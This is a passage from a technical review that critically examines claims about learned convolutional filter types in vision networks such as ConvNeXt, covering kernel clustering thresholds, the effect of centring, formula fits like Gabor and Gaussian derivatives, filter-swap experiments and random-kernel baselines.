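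A person therefore names about ten stretches of a line instead of a million kernels. The number of types is still a human choice. The introduction to *Unveiling the Unseen* lists eight and the description of the method lists ten, apparently because the ten include two rare second-derivative types. For 5×5 kernels, the team added two "square" types. The autoencoder fitted 3×3 kernels badly, so the team clustered those with k-means, a standard technique that needs the number of clusters in advance, and chose ten.

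### How many kernels get a name

The share of kernels that the method can assign varies widely. The table lists some results for 7×7 kernels. ImageNet-1k is the standard collection with 1,000 categories, and ImageNet-22k is much larger.

| Network | Training images | Accuracy on ImageNet | Kernels assigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXtV2 tiny | ImageNet-22k | 83.9% | 98.16% |
| ConvNeXtV2 tiny | ImageNet-1k | 83.0% | 97.33% |
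| ConvNeXtV2 large | ImageNet-1k | 84.3% | 90.82% |
| ConvNeXtV2 huge | ImageNet-1k | 86.3% | 82.08% |
| ConvNeXtV2 huge | ImageNet-22k | 88.7% | 92.41% |
| ConvNeXt tiny | ImageNet-1k | 82.1% | 95.21% |
| HorNet tiny | ImageNet-1k | 82.8% | 80.71% |
| MogaNet small | ImageNet-1k | 83.4% | 78.87% |
| ConvMixer | ImageNet-1k | 80.1% | 56.64% |

Among 7×7 networks, the largest MogaNet has the lowest share, at 55.30%. For 5×5 kernels, the share ranges from 49.78% in a small EfficientNet to 87.09% in MobileNetV3, but the stricter threshold makes these figures hard to compare with the others.

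Babaiee and colleagues conclude that more accurate models generally have more kernels that fit the types, and they suggest a link with the ability to generalise. Their figures don't support this within a model family. Among the ConvNeXtV2 networks trained on ImageNet-1k, accuracy rises with size from 83.0% to 86.3%, while the share of kernels assigned to a type falls from 97.33% to 82.08%. The largest versions of HorNet and MogaNet also have lower shares than the smallest. The claim that more training data makes kernels easier to assign holds for ConvNeXtV2, but in the original ConvNeXt, the tiny version's share falls from 95.21% to 88.09% with the larger training dataset.

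The proportions of the types by layer appear only in bar charts. In ConvNeXtV2 tiny, on-centre and off-centre kernels dominate the early layers and are the two most common types overall, followed by crosses and then the edge types. Crosses become more common with depth, and in the last layer almost all kernels of the common types are crosses. EfficientNet-B4 has far fewer crosses. On-centre and off-centre kernels are also its most common types overall, but "others" is the largest class in its first layer of 5×5 kernels. One layer of HorNet tiny has almost no kernels that could be assigned to a type, and the team could not find out why.

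The share of kernels classified across a whole network is weak evidence about early filters. ConvNeXtV2 tiny has 6,624 depthwise kernels in 18 layers, with only 288 in the first three layers and 5,760 in the last twelve. A classified share of 97.33% leaves about 177 kernels without a type. If all of these were in the first three layers, the method would have failed on about 60% of the kernels there.

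The boundary between "centre" and "cross" also seems to differ between versions of a network. Centres and crosses occur in one set of proportions in 11 of the 18 ConvNeXtV2 versions and in a different set in the other seven. When Babaiee and colleagues merged the crosses with the corresponding centre types, the difference disappeared, and the "on" and "off" kernels were nearly equal in number in every version. Centres and crosses may be a single type of kernel whose arms vary in strength.

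The even split between "on" and "off" may arise because the sign of a ConvNeXt kernel is close to arbitrary, and signs assigned at random would split evenly. In a ConvNeXt block, the output of a depthwise kernel is normalised but not rectified before the 1×1 convolution mixes the channels. Reversing every sign in a kernel and in the mixing weights that receive its output would therefore hardly change the network's output. InceptionV1 has a rectification after each filter, so its on-centre and off-centre units carry different information.

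### What a threshold of 0.3 lets through

*Unveiling the Unseen* does not define cosine dissimilarity, but the term usually means one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors, here a kernel and a decoded shape. On that reading, a threshold of 0.3 admits any kernel with a cosine above 0.7, which is an angle of up to about 46°. The square of the cosine is the fraction of the kernel's energy (the sum of its squared weights) that the shape accounts for. At the threshold this fraction is 0.49, so 51% of the energy is unexplained. For 5×5 kernels the limit is about 37°, with 36% of the energy unexplained.

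A diagonal edge detector shows how much this allows. If the underlying DoG is round, its slope along the diagonal is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\,(\mathrm{dx}+\mathrm{dy})$$

where dx and dy stand for the horizontal and vertical slopes. The two are equally strong and at right angles to each other as vectors, so the diagonal pattern has a cosine of 0.707 with each, and a dissimilarity of 0.293. A perfect 45° edge detector would therefore pass the test for 7×7 kernels and go down as a horizontal or vertical one. So would a detector of the same form at any other angle, since no direction is more than 45° from one of the axes.

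Noise can also pass if one weight is large. If one of the decoded on-centre shapes is close to a single bright pixel, a kernel whose middle weight is seven times the standard deviation of the other 48 would have a cosine of about 0.71 with that shape, even if those 48 weights were random.

These are limiting cases. Many kernels probably lie well inside the limit, since the random samples that Babaiee and colleagues display for each type look clean. The team thinks the threshold is too strict for ConvMixer, because they suspect that its kernels follow the same patterns beneath the noise. However, they report only the share of kernels below the threshold, not the full distribution of dissimilarities, so readers can't tell how far the 97% would fall if the threshold were, say, 0.15.

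They also report no baseline for chance, but it's possible to calculate one for kernels of pure noise. After centring, a noise kernel points in a random direction in 48 dimensions, and the probability that it falls within 46° of a given shape is about one in 90 million. Even with 10,000 shapes, fewer than one noise kernel in 9,000 would match any of them. The same calculation for 5×5 kernels gives less than 1%. For 3×3 kernels, which have only eight dimensions after centring, a threshold of 0.3 would let nearly 2% of noise kernels match any given shape, which helps explain why the method worked poorly at that size.

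So unstructured noise doesn't explain the high shares. But any trained kernel that is smooth, or has most of its weight near the middle, is much more likely to pass than noise is. A stricter baseline would be artificial kernels that match the trained ones in smoothness and concentration of weight but are otherwise random. If 80% of those passed, a share of 82% for a real network would mean little.

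The paper's nearest thing to a baseline comes from sorting a ConvMixer's kernels as it trained from random weights for 50 epochs (passes through the training images). After five epochs, no type made up more than about 15% of any layer. The shares then grew gradually, with on-centre kernels appearing first, so training does produce these shapes. The paper gives 56.65% as the total after 50 epochs, the same figure as for the published, fully trained ConvMixer, so it may not come from a separate measurement.

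A high share of assignable kernels need not come from learning. Babaiee and colleagues trained a second ConvMixer whose kernels started out as on-centre, off-centre, cross and derivative shapes. After 50 epochs, 96.03% of them were still assignable, and the proportions of the types had barely changed. The network's accuracy was 69.01%, against 66.35% for the network with random starting weights, in a single run of each. The shapes are evidently useful or at least harmless in this network, but the 96% mostly reflects the shapes the kernels started with.

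The shapes also depend on the training images. When the team trained the same architecture on ten ImageNet categories without protection against overfitting, or on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures, it developed no clear patterns. The team judged this by looking at samples and did not report the shares of kernels assigned to clusters.

### Separate types or a continuous range

Assigning a high share of kernels to types would not prove that the types are distinct. The decoder turns a continuous range of codes into a continuous range of shapes, so there are intermediate shapes between neighbouring types, and a kernel that matches one of these still gets one of the two names. A shortage of kernels near the boundaries between types would be evidence of real groups. Babaiee and colleagues provide one relevant plot, for which they used PCA, which finds the directions in which the kernels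 vary most, to reduce each of ConvNeXt's 7×7 kernels to three numbers. The plot shows four clear clusters, fewer than the eight or ten types they name, and they report no measure of how well separated the clusters are.

*CNN Filter DB* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2022) analyses a larger collection, with 1,464,797,156 kernels of 3×3 weights from 647 published networks. The networks had been trained on 71 datasets for 11 kinds of task, and most of the kernels belong to ordinary convolutions. Gavrikov and Keuper divided each kernel by its largest absolute weight, applied PCA, and compared groups of networks by how their kernels were distributed along each of the nine components. They did not sort the kernels into types.

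They did measure what chance would produce. For each layer they computed the entropy

$$H=-\sum_{i=1}^{9}a_i\log_{10}a_i$$

where $a_i$ is the fraction of the variance along component $i$. If all the kernels are scaled copies of one pattern, $H$ is 0. If the variance is spread evenly over the nine components, as with random weights, $H$ reaches its maximum of about 0.95. Gavrikov and Keuper generated layers of random kernels in various sizes, fitted a curve to the lowest entropies that these produced, and called any layer above the curve random. Trained layers averaged 0.69, with a decline from about 0.75 to 0.5 as depth increased. One group did look random by this test, the networks that learn to tell real images from generated ones. A similar test for the types in *Unveiling the Unseen* would take little effort.

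Clusters in a plot of kernels can also reflect redundancy, without any difference in function. When Gavrikov and Keuper plotted one component against another for layers in their database, they expected healthy layers to form a single round cloud. Separate clumps indicated layers with many near-copies of the same kernel or many kernels close to zero, which they take as a sign that the network was too large for its task. This caution does not apply directly to ConvNeXt's depthwise kernels, because an ordinary layer combines spatial pattern and channel mixing in the same weights. Babaiee and colleagues found no visible structure in random samples of ordinary kernels from VGG, ResNet and DenseNet, so their types describe depthwise kernels and don't extend to networks like InceptionV1.

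### What centring does to a blur

The subtraction at the start of the method causes a more serious problem than the threshold, because it can make a kernel look like something it is not. Take a small blur, which replaces each value with a weighted average of its neighbourhood:

$$\frac{1}{16}\begin{pmatrix}1&2&1\\2&4&2\\1&2&1\end{pmatrix}-\frac19\approx\begin{pmatrix}-0.049&0.014&-0.049\\0.014&0.139&0.014\\-0.049&0.014&-0.049\end{pmatrix}$$

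Every weight in the original is positive, so positive input anywhere in the field raises the response. The mean weight is 1/9. After the program subtracts it, the middle is strongly positive, the sides are close to zero and the corners are negative. The effect is even clearer in a 7×7 kernel, where 40 zeros surround the same nine weights. The mean is then 0.020, so the subtraction changes all 40 zeros to −0.020 and gives the blur a complete inhibitory surround.

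Centring can also produce a false off-centre pattern. A kernel with 1 in the middle and 2 in the eight other places only excites, but centring turns it into −0.89 in the middle and +0.11 around it. "Centre-surround" normally implies that the middle and the ring have opposite effects, which they don't in either of these kernels before centring.

Babaiee and colleagues also summed the weights of each uncentred kernel in ConvNeXtV2. The totals for the edge types cluster around zero, as expected. The totals for on-centre and off-centre kernels mirror each other, with more overall weight in the on-centre group, and the crosses have much higher totals. A balanced DoG would have a total of zero, but a clearly positive total doesn't show whether an on-centre kernel is a DoG with a weak surround or a plain blur. Counting the kernels whose middle and ring have opposite signs before centring would show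 how many are DoGs.

Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari (2025), in *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters*, defend setting the constant aside. They argue that the network can compensate for a kernel's base level with the bias terms in the step that combines the channels, so only the spatial variation of the weights matters. Writing out the sum shows the difficulty. If $w$ is the centred kernel, $c$ the constant and $x$ the input under the kernel, then

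$$\sum_{u}(w_u+c)\,x_u=\sum_u w_u x_u+c\sum_u x_u$$

The last term is $c$ times the total input in the neighbourhood, so it varies from place to place and a bias, which is the same everywhere, cannot always cancel it. For the 3×3 blur, $c$ is 1/9, so this term adds 1 to the response in a region where every input is 1, and 0.2 where every input is 0.2. A bias of −1 cancels the term in the bright region but leaves an error of −0.8 in the dim one.

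Other parts of the network could make up some of the difference. If another channel happened to carry a similar local average, the mixing step could subtract it. The normalisation after the depthwise kernel also removes any shift shared by all channels at a given position. Neither cancels the constant exactly for an individual channel. The edge types have totals near zero anyway, so the argument is weakest for the on-centre and off-centre kernels, where it matters most.

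Later work by the same group shows how ambiguous a centred shape is. Starting from shapes on the autoencoder's line, they searched for the smallest set that could replace all the kernels of ConvNeXtV2 tiny. They replaced each kernel with the closest candidate, then repeatedly dropped the candidate whose removal reduced accuracy least. Accuracy held up until eight were left. These eight "master key filters" differ from the eight classes of 2024. Six are edge detectors, one sharpens the image and one is a round blob. The group had constrained each filter's weights to sum to zero.

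When Lindeberg and colleagues fitted formulas to the eight, they treated the blob as a Gaussian blur with no surround. To do so they had to add a constant back, and they chose the one that made the blob as compact as possible, without reference to the constants in the trained kernels. In one of their networks the blob stands in for 4,176 of the 6,624 kernels. The 2024 method would presumably have named many of those on-centre or off-centre. The replacement procedure does not show that the constant is unimportant, because it gives every kernel its own scale and its own constant:

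$$k\approx a f+b$$

Here $f$ is the chosen master filter, and the program picks $a$ and $b$ to fit the original kernel $k$ as closely as possible. Since the weights of $f$ add up to zero, the best $b$ is the mean of $k$, so adding $b$ restores what centring removed.

### Moving kernels between networks

If the shapes are general, kernels from one network should work in another. Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues propose in *The Master Key Filters Hypothesis* (2025) that some sets of kernels are general for visual data, and that depthwise kernels tend to converge to them whatever the dataset, task or architecture. To test this, they repeated a 2014 experiment by Yosinski and colleagues, who had divided ImageNet into man-made and natural categories. Yosinski's group trained a network on one half, copied its first layers into a new network, froze them and trained the remaining layers on the other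 half. Accuracy fell further the more layers they copied, which led to the common view that deeper filters are specialised.

With ConvNeXt tiny, Babaiee and colleagues copied only the depthwise kernels into a new network and froze them. The new network learned all its other weights from the natural categories.

| Depthwise kernels in the new network | Accuracy on natural categories |
|---|---|
| Learned from the natural categories (baseline) | 86.9% |
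| All copied from the man-made network | 86.9% |
| Copied, then shuffled across layers | 86.2% |
| Copied from the first three layers only and repeated throughout | 86.9% |

The loss of 0.7 points from shuffling is small but probably real. Lindeberg and colleagues later trained a similar network on all of ImageNet, and the standard deviation over three runs was below 0.1 points in each condition.

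Shuffling the kernels across layers destroys the layer-by-layer proportions of types shown in the bar charts, but accuracy barely changes. Using kernels from only the first three layers removes anything specific to the later layers, including any crosses that occur only there, without reducing accuracy. The trend from centres to crosses may therefore be a by-product of training and unnecessary for accuracy, at least on this task.

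A kernel can also work on a channel with completely different content. The same on-centre weights might compare amounts of vertical edge in the original network and amounts of green in the new one. The label describes the spatial operation but doesn't specify what the unit detects. The InceptionV1 families are meant to name what a unit detects, so the share of centre-surround kernels in ConvNeXt and the share of centre-surround units in InceptionV1 measure different things.

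How strongly the experiment supports the hypothesis depends on how much of the network could still adapt. The depthwise kernels of ConvNeXtV2 tiny contain about 325,000 weights, 1.2% of its 28 million, and ConvNeXt tiny is similar in size. The other 99% could adjust to whatever kernels the network was given. Babaiee and colleagues also copied all 49 convolutional layers of ResNet-50, an ordinary network, and it kept 92.5% of its original accuracy. But that left only the final classifying layer to train, so the two tests were very different.

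The comparison does not include a network with frozen random kernels. If such a network reached 86%, the transfer results would show only that the mixing step can work with almost any kernels, whereas if it reached 60%, they would be good evidence that the learned shapes matter. Given the doubts about centring, a network whose frozen kernels were all the same simple blur would also be a useful control.

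Transfers between more distant datasets come closer to answering this. Babaiee and colleagues trained ConvNeXt Femto, a small version of the network, from scratch on about 4,000 photographs of cats and dogs, and it reached 36.3% accuracy. When they froze its trained kernels and retrained everything else, it reached 52.4%. Kernels from a network trained on pictures of food gave 61.9%, and even kernels from a network trained on only about 2,000 photographs of flowers gave 45.2%. Accuracy varied by more than 16 points depending on the source of the kernels, so the mixing step can't fully compensate for differences between them.

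The pet results only loosely fit the team's conclusion that kernels from larger datasets consistently work better. Kernels from ImageNet, with 1.2 million images, raised accuracy by 3.6 points over the network's own frozen kernels, while kernels from STL-10, with 5,000 images, raised it by 7.6. Sketches gave the largest gain, 11.5 points. It's hard to see why the gains would differ so much if all these networks had converged to the same master set.

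After allowing for networks with many degenerate kernels, Gavrikov and Keuper found that the distributions of their 3×3 kernels differed little between tasks or kinds of image. The distributions differed more between layers, especially between the first or last tenth of a network and the rest. Retraining also gave less consistent results in some architectures. Copies of ResNet-9 trained from different random starting weights had almost identical distributions, while the differences between copies of MobileNetV2, which relies on depthwise kernels, were up to about 50 times as large.

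Babaiee and colleagues also tried the reverse transfer, freezing the 1×1 mixing weights and letting the network learn new depthwise kernels. On the food photographs, a network with its own mixing weights frozen reached only 63.6%, against 87.3% with its own depthwise kernels frozen. Because the frozen weights came from the same task, their specialisation to a task cannot explain the drop. The team suspects that training has trouble finding good kernels to fit fixed mixing weights, and the kernels it produced were noisier than usual.

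## Fitting formulas to filters and swapping the formulas in

Fitting a formula to a kernel gives it a name, as clustering does, but also gives numbers, such as an angle and a width, and a measurable error. Researchers can then test the formula by replacing the kernel with it and checking whether the network still works. They have done this with Gabor filters and with Gaussian derivatives, which are the slopes of a Gaussian bump in a chosen direction.

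### What a good fit establishes

Fitting a Gabor filter to a 7×7 kernel means finding the parameters that bring the formula's values at the 49 grid points closest to the weights, usually by minimising the sum of squared differences. The eight parameters are the six in the formula and the two coordinates of its centre. Researchers often report the quality of the fit as a correlation $r$, which is the cosine of the angle between the learned kernel and the fitted formula after subtracting the mean from each. The formula leaves a fraction $1-r^2$ of the kernel's variance unexplained, so a correlation of 0.9 leaves 19% unexplained.

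A correlation that high is not luck. A formula that was linear in eight parameters would reach only about 0.4 on pure noise, and the Gabor formula, which is not linear, probably does somewhat better. But a high correlation doesn't single out one formula. Across the stripes, an edge-type Gabor filter is a sine wave under a Gaussian envelope, and for a long wavelength

$$e^{-x^2/2\sigma^2}\sin\!\left(\frac{2\pi x}{\lambda}\right)\approx\frac{2\pi x}{\lambda}\,e^{-x^2/2\sigma^2}$$

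The right-hand side is, up to a constant factor, the first derivative of a Gaussian. So if a Gaussian derivative fits a kernel well, some Gabor filter does too.

The correlation is also a poor guide to how similarly the two filters respond. If every weight in a 7×7 kernel is 0.02 higher than in the formula, the correlation is still 1, but the responses to a uniform patch of brightness 1 differ by 0.98. If the errors alternate between +0.02 and −0.02 like a chessboard, the correlation falls below 1, but the responses to that patch differ by only 0.02. Real photographs are more like the uniform patch than a chessboard. Chowers and Weiss (2022), in *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?*, found correlations above 0.5 between pixels ten apart.

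### The best 48 of 64 filters

Bertoni, Montobbio and colleagues (2021), in *Emergence of Lie symmetries in functional architectures learned by CNNs*, trained a classifier on greyscale CIFAR-10 images. Each image passes through a single 11×11 filter and then a layer of 64 filters, each 7×7. They fitted Gabor filters to this layer and report a mean correlation of 92.61%, which leaves about 14% of the variance unexplained.

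That mean covers only the 48 filters with the highest correlations. Bertoni and colleagues note that some filters have more complex shapes, neither Gaussian nor Gabor-like, and they give no average for the 16 they left out. The whole layer's mean can't be higher than the mean for these 48, and it could be much lower. If the other 16 had a mean correlation of 50%, for example, the whole layer's mean would be 82%.

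The selection made sense for studying how the layer's sideways connections depend on the angle between filters, because that requires filters with a definite angle. But the paper's abstract omits the restriction and describes the layer's filters in general as well approximated by Gabor functions. Determining how many early filters are Gabor filters requires all 64 correlations, or at least the share above a threshold fixed in advance.

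Dividing up the fitted numbers can also create categories. Bertoni and colleagues split their 48 filters into "even" ones, which resemble bars, and "odd" ones, which resemble edges, with the boundary at a phase of 45°. The phase can take any value, so two nearly identical filters at 44° and 46° get different labels.

They fitted a simpler formula to their single 11×11 filter: the Laplacian of a Gaussian, which is the sum of a Gaussian's second derivatives in the two directions. It has a round centre and a ring of opposite sign, much like a difference of Gaussians. The correlation was 93.67%. They adjusted only the width, so this is stronger evidence than a similar correlation from a formula with eight adjustable numbers, although it concerns only one filter.

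### Eight formulas for ConvNeXt

Lindeberg and colleagues fitted formulas to the eight "master key filters" that stand in for all the depthwise kernels of ConvNeXtV2 tiny. All eight formulas start from a small Gaussian blur, and seven combine it with differences between nearby pixels.

| Filters | Formula | Fitted width in pixels | Kernels they stand in for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Blur, then the difference between the middle pixel and one neighbour (above, below, left or right) | 0.46–0.76 | 674 |
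| 5–6 | Blur, then the difference between the two pixels on either side of the middle (horizontal or vertical) | 0.89–1.11 | 859 |
| 7 | The input minus a multiple of the Laplacian of its blurred version | 0.65–0.68 | 915 |
| 8 | Blur only | 0.60–0.61 | 4,176 |

Filters 1 to 4 are off-centre edge detectors. A difference between two adjacent pixels is centred halfway between them, so the expected displacement is 0.5 pixels. The measured displacements are between 0.56 and 0.69 pixels. Filters 5 and 6 are centred edge detectors at a coarser scale.

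Sampling an ordinary Gaussian as narrow as these at whole pixels distorts it slightly. Lindeberg and colleagues use a version defined directly on the grid. In one dimension, the weight at pixel $n$ is

$$T(n;\sigma)=e^{-\sigma^2}I_n(\sigma^2)$$

where $I_n$ is a standard function, the modified Bessel function of order $n$. The weights add up to 1 and their variance is exactly $\sigma^2$. The two-dimensional blur multiplies a horizontal copy by a vertical one. At a width of 0.6, the middle pixel gets 52% of the total weight and each of its four nearest neighbours gets 9%. So Filter 8 passes on its input with only a light blur.

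Filter 7 is the one formula of the eight with a centre-surround shape. It sharpens the input by exaggerating the difference between a point and its neighbourhood:

$$h_7=\delta-\gamma\,\nabla^2 T$$

Here $\delta$ is a kernel with 1 in the middle and 0 elsewhere, $\nabla^2$ is the Laplacian, and the fitted $\gamma$ is about 0.52. With the fitted width, the middle weight is about +1.73 and the surrounding weights add up to −0.73. These figures make the depth of the ring look more certain than it is, because Lindeberg and colleagues had to choose a constant to add back, as they did for the blob.

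The formulas match some of the filters only loosely. An ideal horizontal or vertical edge detector ignores a slope in brightness at right angles to the one it detects, but Filter 2 responds to such a slope 29% as strongly as to one in the right direction, and Filter 3 responds 12% as strongly. The learned filters also have irregular non-zero weights near the rim, where the formulas give weights of almost zero.

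None of the eight filters is diagonal. In principle a network can make a diagonal filter by adding a horizontal and a vertical edge detector, but Lindeberg and colleagues point out that a depthwise network never adds two kernels applied to the same channel, so this account describes the population of filters only roughly. They suggest a ninth filter, a mixed second derivative, to cover more directions for bar-like patterns, but they did not test it.

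### Four ways to choose the width

The width of the blur is the main thing left to fit, and Lindeberg and colleagues tried four methods.

Method A takes the absolute values of the learned filter's weights and measures how far they spread from their middle, with the rim counting for less. It then converts the spread into a width using the equations for a continuous Gaussian. For the blob, the measured horizontal variance is 0.152, which gives a width of $\sigma=\sqrt{2\times0.152}$, or 0.55. Method B applies the same measurement to the discrete formula and adjusts the formula's width until the two spreads match, which gives 0.61. Methods C and D compare the weights directly, with C minimising the sum of the absolute differences and D the sum of the squared differences. Each has one variant with separate horizontal and vertical widths (C1 and D1) and one with a single width (C2 and D2). Filter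 7 has a second parameter, for which methods A and B use the values found by C and D.

All the methods give the blob a width between 0.55 and 0.64, but their results for the edge detectors vary more. For Filter 4, the vertical width is 0.46 by Method B and zero by Method D1. For Filter 5, the horizontal width ranges from 1.08 to 1.39. When a formula matches a filter only loosely, the fitted parameters depend partly on the chosen measure of error.

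### Swapping without retraining

Lindeberg and colleagues then replaced every depthwise kernel in a trained ConvNeXtV2 tiny with the closest of the eight formulas, each with its own best scale and constant, and left the other weights unchanged. They measured accuracy on ImageNet.

| Method | How it chooses the width | Accuracy after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| A | Spread, continuous equations | 63.96% |
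| B | Spread, discrete formula | 65.70% |
| C1 | Absolute differences, two widths | 62.70% |
| C2 | Absolute differences, one width | 60.97% |
| D1 | Squared differences, two widths | 62.33% |
| D2 | Squared differences, one width | 63.80% |

Swapping the formulas in is a harder test than measuring resemblance, because a formula's errors pass through all the later layers. The test counts an error only to the extent that it changes the network's answers, whereas a correlation treats all errors of equal size alike. The two measures disagree on methods D1 and D2. D1 has more freedom, so it fits the eight filters at least as closely by squared error, but its accuracy is 1.5 points lower. With 50,000 test images, this gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

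The network with its own kernels reaches about 82.8%, so even the best set of formulas lowers accuracy by 17 points. Guessing would give 0.1%, so the formulas evidently preserve much but not all of what the kernels do. The comparison doesn't include the eight master filters themselves, so it can't separate the loss from using formulas from the loss due to having only eight shapes.

### Retraining around the formulas

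The loss nearly disappears when the rest of the network can adapt. Lindeberg and colleagues put the Method B formulas into the network, froze them and trained the other weights for 300 epochs. The results are averages over three runs, with standard deviations.

| Depthwise kernels | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Learned freely | 82.794 ± 0.091% |
| Eight master filters, frozen | 82.695 ± 0.021% |
| Eight formulas (Method B), frozen | 82.545 ± 0.029% |
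| Eight formulas with trainable widths | 82.609 ± 0.055% |

The formulas score 0.25 points lower than free learning and 0.15 points lower than the master filters they approximate. Both differences are small but larger than the variation between runs would explain. The master filters score 0.1 points lower than free learning, which may be chance.

Lindeberg and colleagues describe this as training from scratch, but the network's other weights came from a ConvNeXtV2 tiny already trained to fill in hidden parts of images. The freely learned network had the same start, so the comparison is fair in that respect, but the experiment doesn't show that a network with these formulas could reach 82.5% from random weights. The choice of formula for each of the 6,624 positions also came from a fully trained network, so the formulas replaced the exact shapes of the kernels, but ordinary learning still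 determined which kind of kernel went where. That placement may matter little, since shuffling kernels across layers lowered ConvNeXt tiny's accuracy by only 0.7 points in the earlier transfer experiment.

The run with trainable widths suggests that accuracy is not very sensitive to the exact widths. The average horizontal width of Filter 5 ended at 0.63, compared with 1.11 by Method B, and the widths of the blob varied greatly from kernel to kernel. Accuracy rose by 0.06 points, which is within the noise. This run also used an ordinary sampled Gaussian, because the training software could not adjust widths through the Bessel function. Lindeberg and colleagues conclude that the shapes matter more than their exact parameters. The result also means that retrained accuracy is a poor way to distinguish between versions of a formula whose widths differ by almost a factor of two.

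### How well random kernels do

Training a network's other weights can largely compensate for spatial kernels with no meaningful shape. In *The Power of Linear Combinations*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2023) froze every spatial kernel at its random starting values and trained only the remaining weights, including the 1×1 convolutions. On ImageNet, most of the networks they tried lost between 3.21 and 8.19 points of accuracy. ResNet-18, which has no 1×1 convolutions after its spatial ones, lost 35.34.

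The 1×1 convolutions make the difference because mixing outputs is equivalent to mixing kernels. If kernels $k_1$ and $k_2$ act on the same input $x$, then

$$a_1(k_1*x)+a_2(k_2*x)=(a_1k_1+a_2k_2)*x$$

where $*$ is convolution and $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the mixing weights. Nine random 3×3 kernels are almost certain to be independent of one another, so some weighted sum of them equals any 3×3 kernel one could want. Rectification and normalisation between the two steps interfere with this, and so does a depthwise layout, where each kernel sees a different channel. Even so, the networks that lost 8 points or less include two versions of MobileNet, which uses depthwise kernels.

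Enough mixing can eliminate the loss in accuracy. Gavrikov and Keuper gave each layer of a small ResNet 128 times as many random filters as it had outputs and used a 1×1 convolution to combine them directly. This network reached 91.89% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 91.60% for the ordinary one.

The 0.25-point loss is much smaller than the 3 to 8 points lost with random kernels, so the formulas probably do capture something useful about the shapes. The comparison is rough, because the architectures differ and Gavrikov and Keuper report a single run per network on ImageNet. They also find that learning matters more for larger kernels, so random 7×7 kernels might do even worse in ConvNeXt. But a network can reach most of its accuracy with kernels that no one would call blobs or edge detectors. High accuracy after retraining shows that a set of formulas is sufficient, and other sets may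 be sufficient too.

The choice of kernels may hardly matter for the first layer alone. Chowers and Weiss froze the first layer of VGG networks at random values and saw almost no change in the deeper networks' accuracy on CIFAR-10, apparently because later layers compensated. When the first layers were trained, they consistently became most sensitive to patterns of intermediate fineness. The same preference appeared when the training labels were random, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.96 between the two sensitivity profiles. Chowers and Weiss attribute it to the statistics of the images and the way training proceeds, rather than to any benefit for recognition. A formula can therefore accurately describe a first-layer filter that the network did not need.

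Replacing early filters lowered accuracy more in older networks. *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014), by Yosinski and colleagues, reports that accuracy on ImageNet dropped quickly when the first one or two layers were random, and fell almost to chance with three or more. So whether the rest of a network can learn to compensate for substitute filters depends on the architecture and the training method as well as on the substitutes.

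### Networks built with formulas from the start

A designer can build a layer that can only produce filters of a given form and let training set the parameters, instead of fitting a formula to learned weights. Pérez, Alfarra and colleagues did this with Gabor filters in *Gabor Layers Enhance Network Robustness* (2019). Each set of trainable parameters generates several filters at evenly spaced, fixed angles. The layer applies every filter to every input channel, rectifies the results and mixes them with a 1×1 convolution. Pérez and colleagues replaced the first three layers of VGG16 and only the first layer of the other networks.

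| Dataset | Network | Ordinary layers | Gabor layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | WideResNet | 96.62% | 96.70% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG16 | 92.03% | 91.35% |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet | 77.68% | 76.86% |
| CIFAR-100 | AlexNet | 46.48% | 45.15% |
| CIFAR-100 | VGG16 | 67.54% | 64.49% |

Most of the losses are about a point or less, and the largest, 3.05 points, is in a network with three replaced layers. Pérez and colleagues also cite a 2019 result by Alekseev and Bobe, who matched AlexNet's usual accuracy on ImageNet with a Gabor first layer. Gabor filters are evidently enough for a first layer, although the Gabor layer also adds a rectification and a mixing step that an ordinary layer lacks, and the mixing step can compensate for poor kernels.

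Pérez and colleagues note that their trained filters look like those of the original AlexNet, with bars, edges and blobs. This is partly because the layer can only produce Gabor filters. The blobs show that a filter can fit the Gabor formula without detecting an oriented edge.

A swap in which the rest of the network cannot adapt would avoid the problem of compensation. Penaud--Polge, Velasco-Forero and Angulo (2022), in *Fully Trainable Gaussian Derivative Convolutional Layer*, came close to this. They took a VGG16 that could tell cats from dogs, replaced its first layer with weighted sums of Gaussian derivatives, froze everything else and trained the new layer. The network reached 97.2%, against 96.4% when they retrained an ordinary first layer in the same way. The later layers worked just as well with the substitute, although they had developed around ordinary filters. However, weighted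 sums of derivatives are very flexible. In another experiment, the team used sets of ten, and ten suitable derivatives can reproduce practically any 3×3 kernel, which has only nine weights. The result may therefore be weak evidence about whether the filters have a Gaussian form.

Networks with nearly equal accuracy on normal images can also behave differently. Pérez and colleagues attacked their networks with tiny pixel changes calculated to cause mistakes. At one strength of attack on CIFAR-10, the ordinary VGG16 still classified 23.63% of the images correctly, and the version with Gabor layers 30.11%. On SVHN the figures were 5.84% and 14.57%. The two versions had differed by less than a percentage point on normal images from both datasets, so someone comparing only that accuracy would have judged the Gabor layers nearly equivalent to the layers they replaced.

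## Training experiments that make centre-surround filters appear or vanish

Researchers test whether a type of filter depends on the network's design or its training images by changing the design or the images and seeing which types appear. Fitting a formula to a trained filter can't show this. In *A Unified Theory of Early Visual Representations from Retina to Cortex*, Lindsey, Ocko and colleagues (2019) made centre-surround units appear by narrowing a single layer.

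### A narrow second layer

Lindsey and colleagues wanted to explain why receptive fields are round in the retina and elongated in the cortex. The first part of their network represents the retina and has two convolutional layers, the first with 32 channels and the second with 1, 2, 4 or 32. With 1, 2 or 4 channels, the second layer is a bottleneck that imitates the limited number of fibres in the optic nerve. The second part of the network represents the brain's visual areas and has up to four convolutional layers of 32 channels each, followed by two fully connected layers. All the kernels are 9×9 and move one pixel at a time. The team trained both parts together to classify greyscale CIFAR-10 images, ten times for each design with different random starting weights.

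With 32 channels in the second layer, most of its units were oriented and none were centre-surround. When the second layer was narrowed to 4, 2 or 1 channels, its units became centre-surround and most units in the third layer were oriented, as in the visual system. Either way, first-layer units had no clear structure, and units beyond the third layer were neither clearly oriented nor round. The results were qualitatively the same for any number of layers after this bottleneck, provided there was at least one; with none, the shapes varied from run to run and were hard to interpret.

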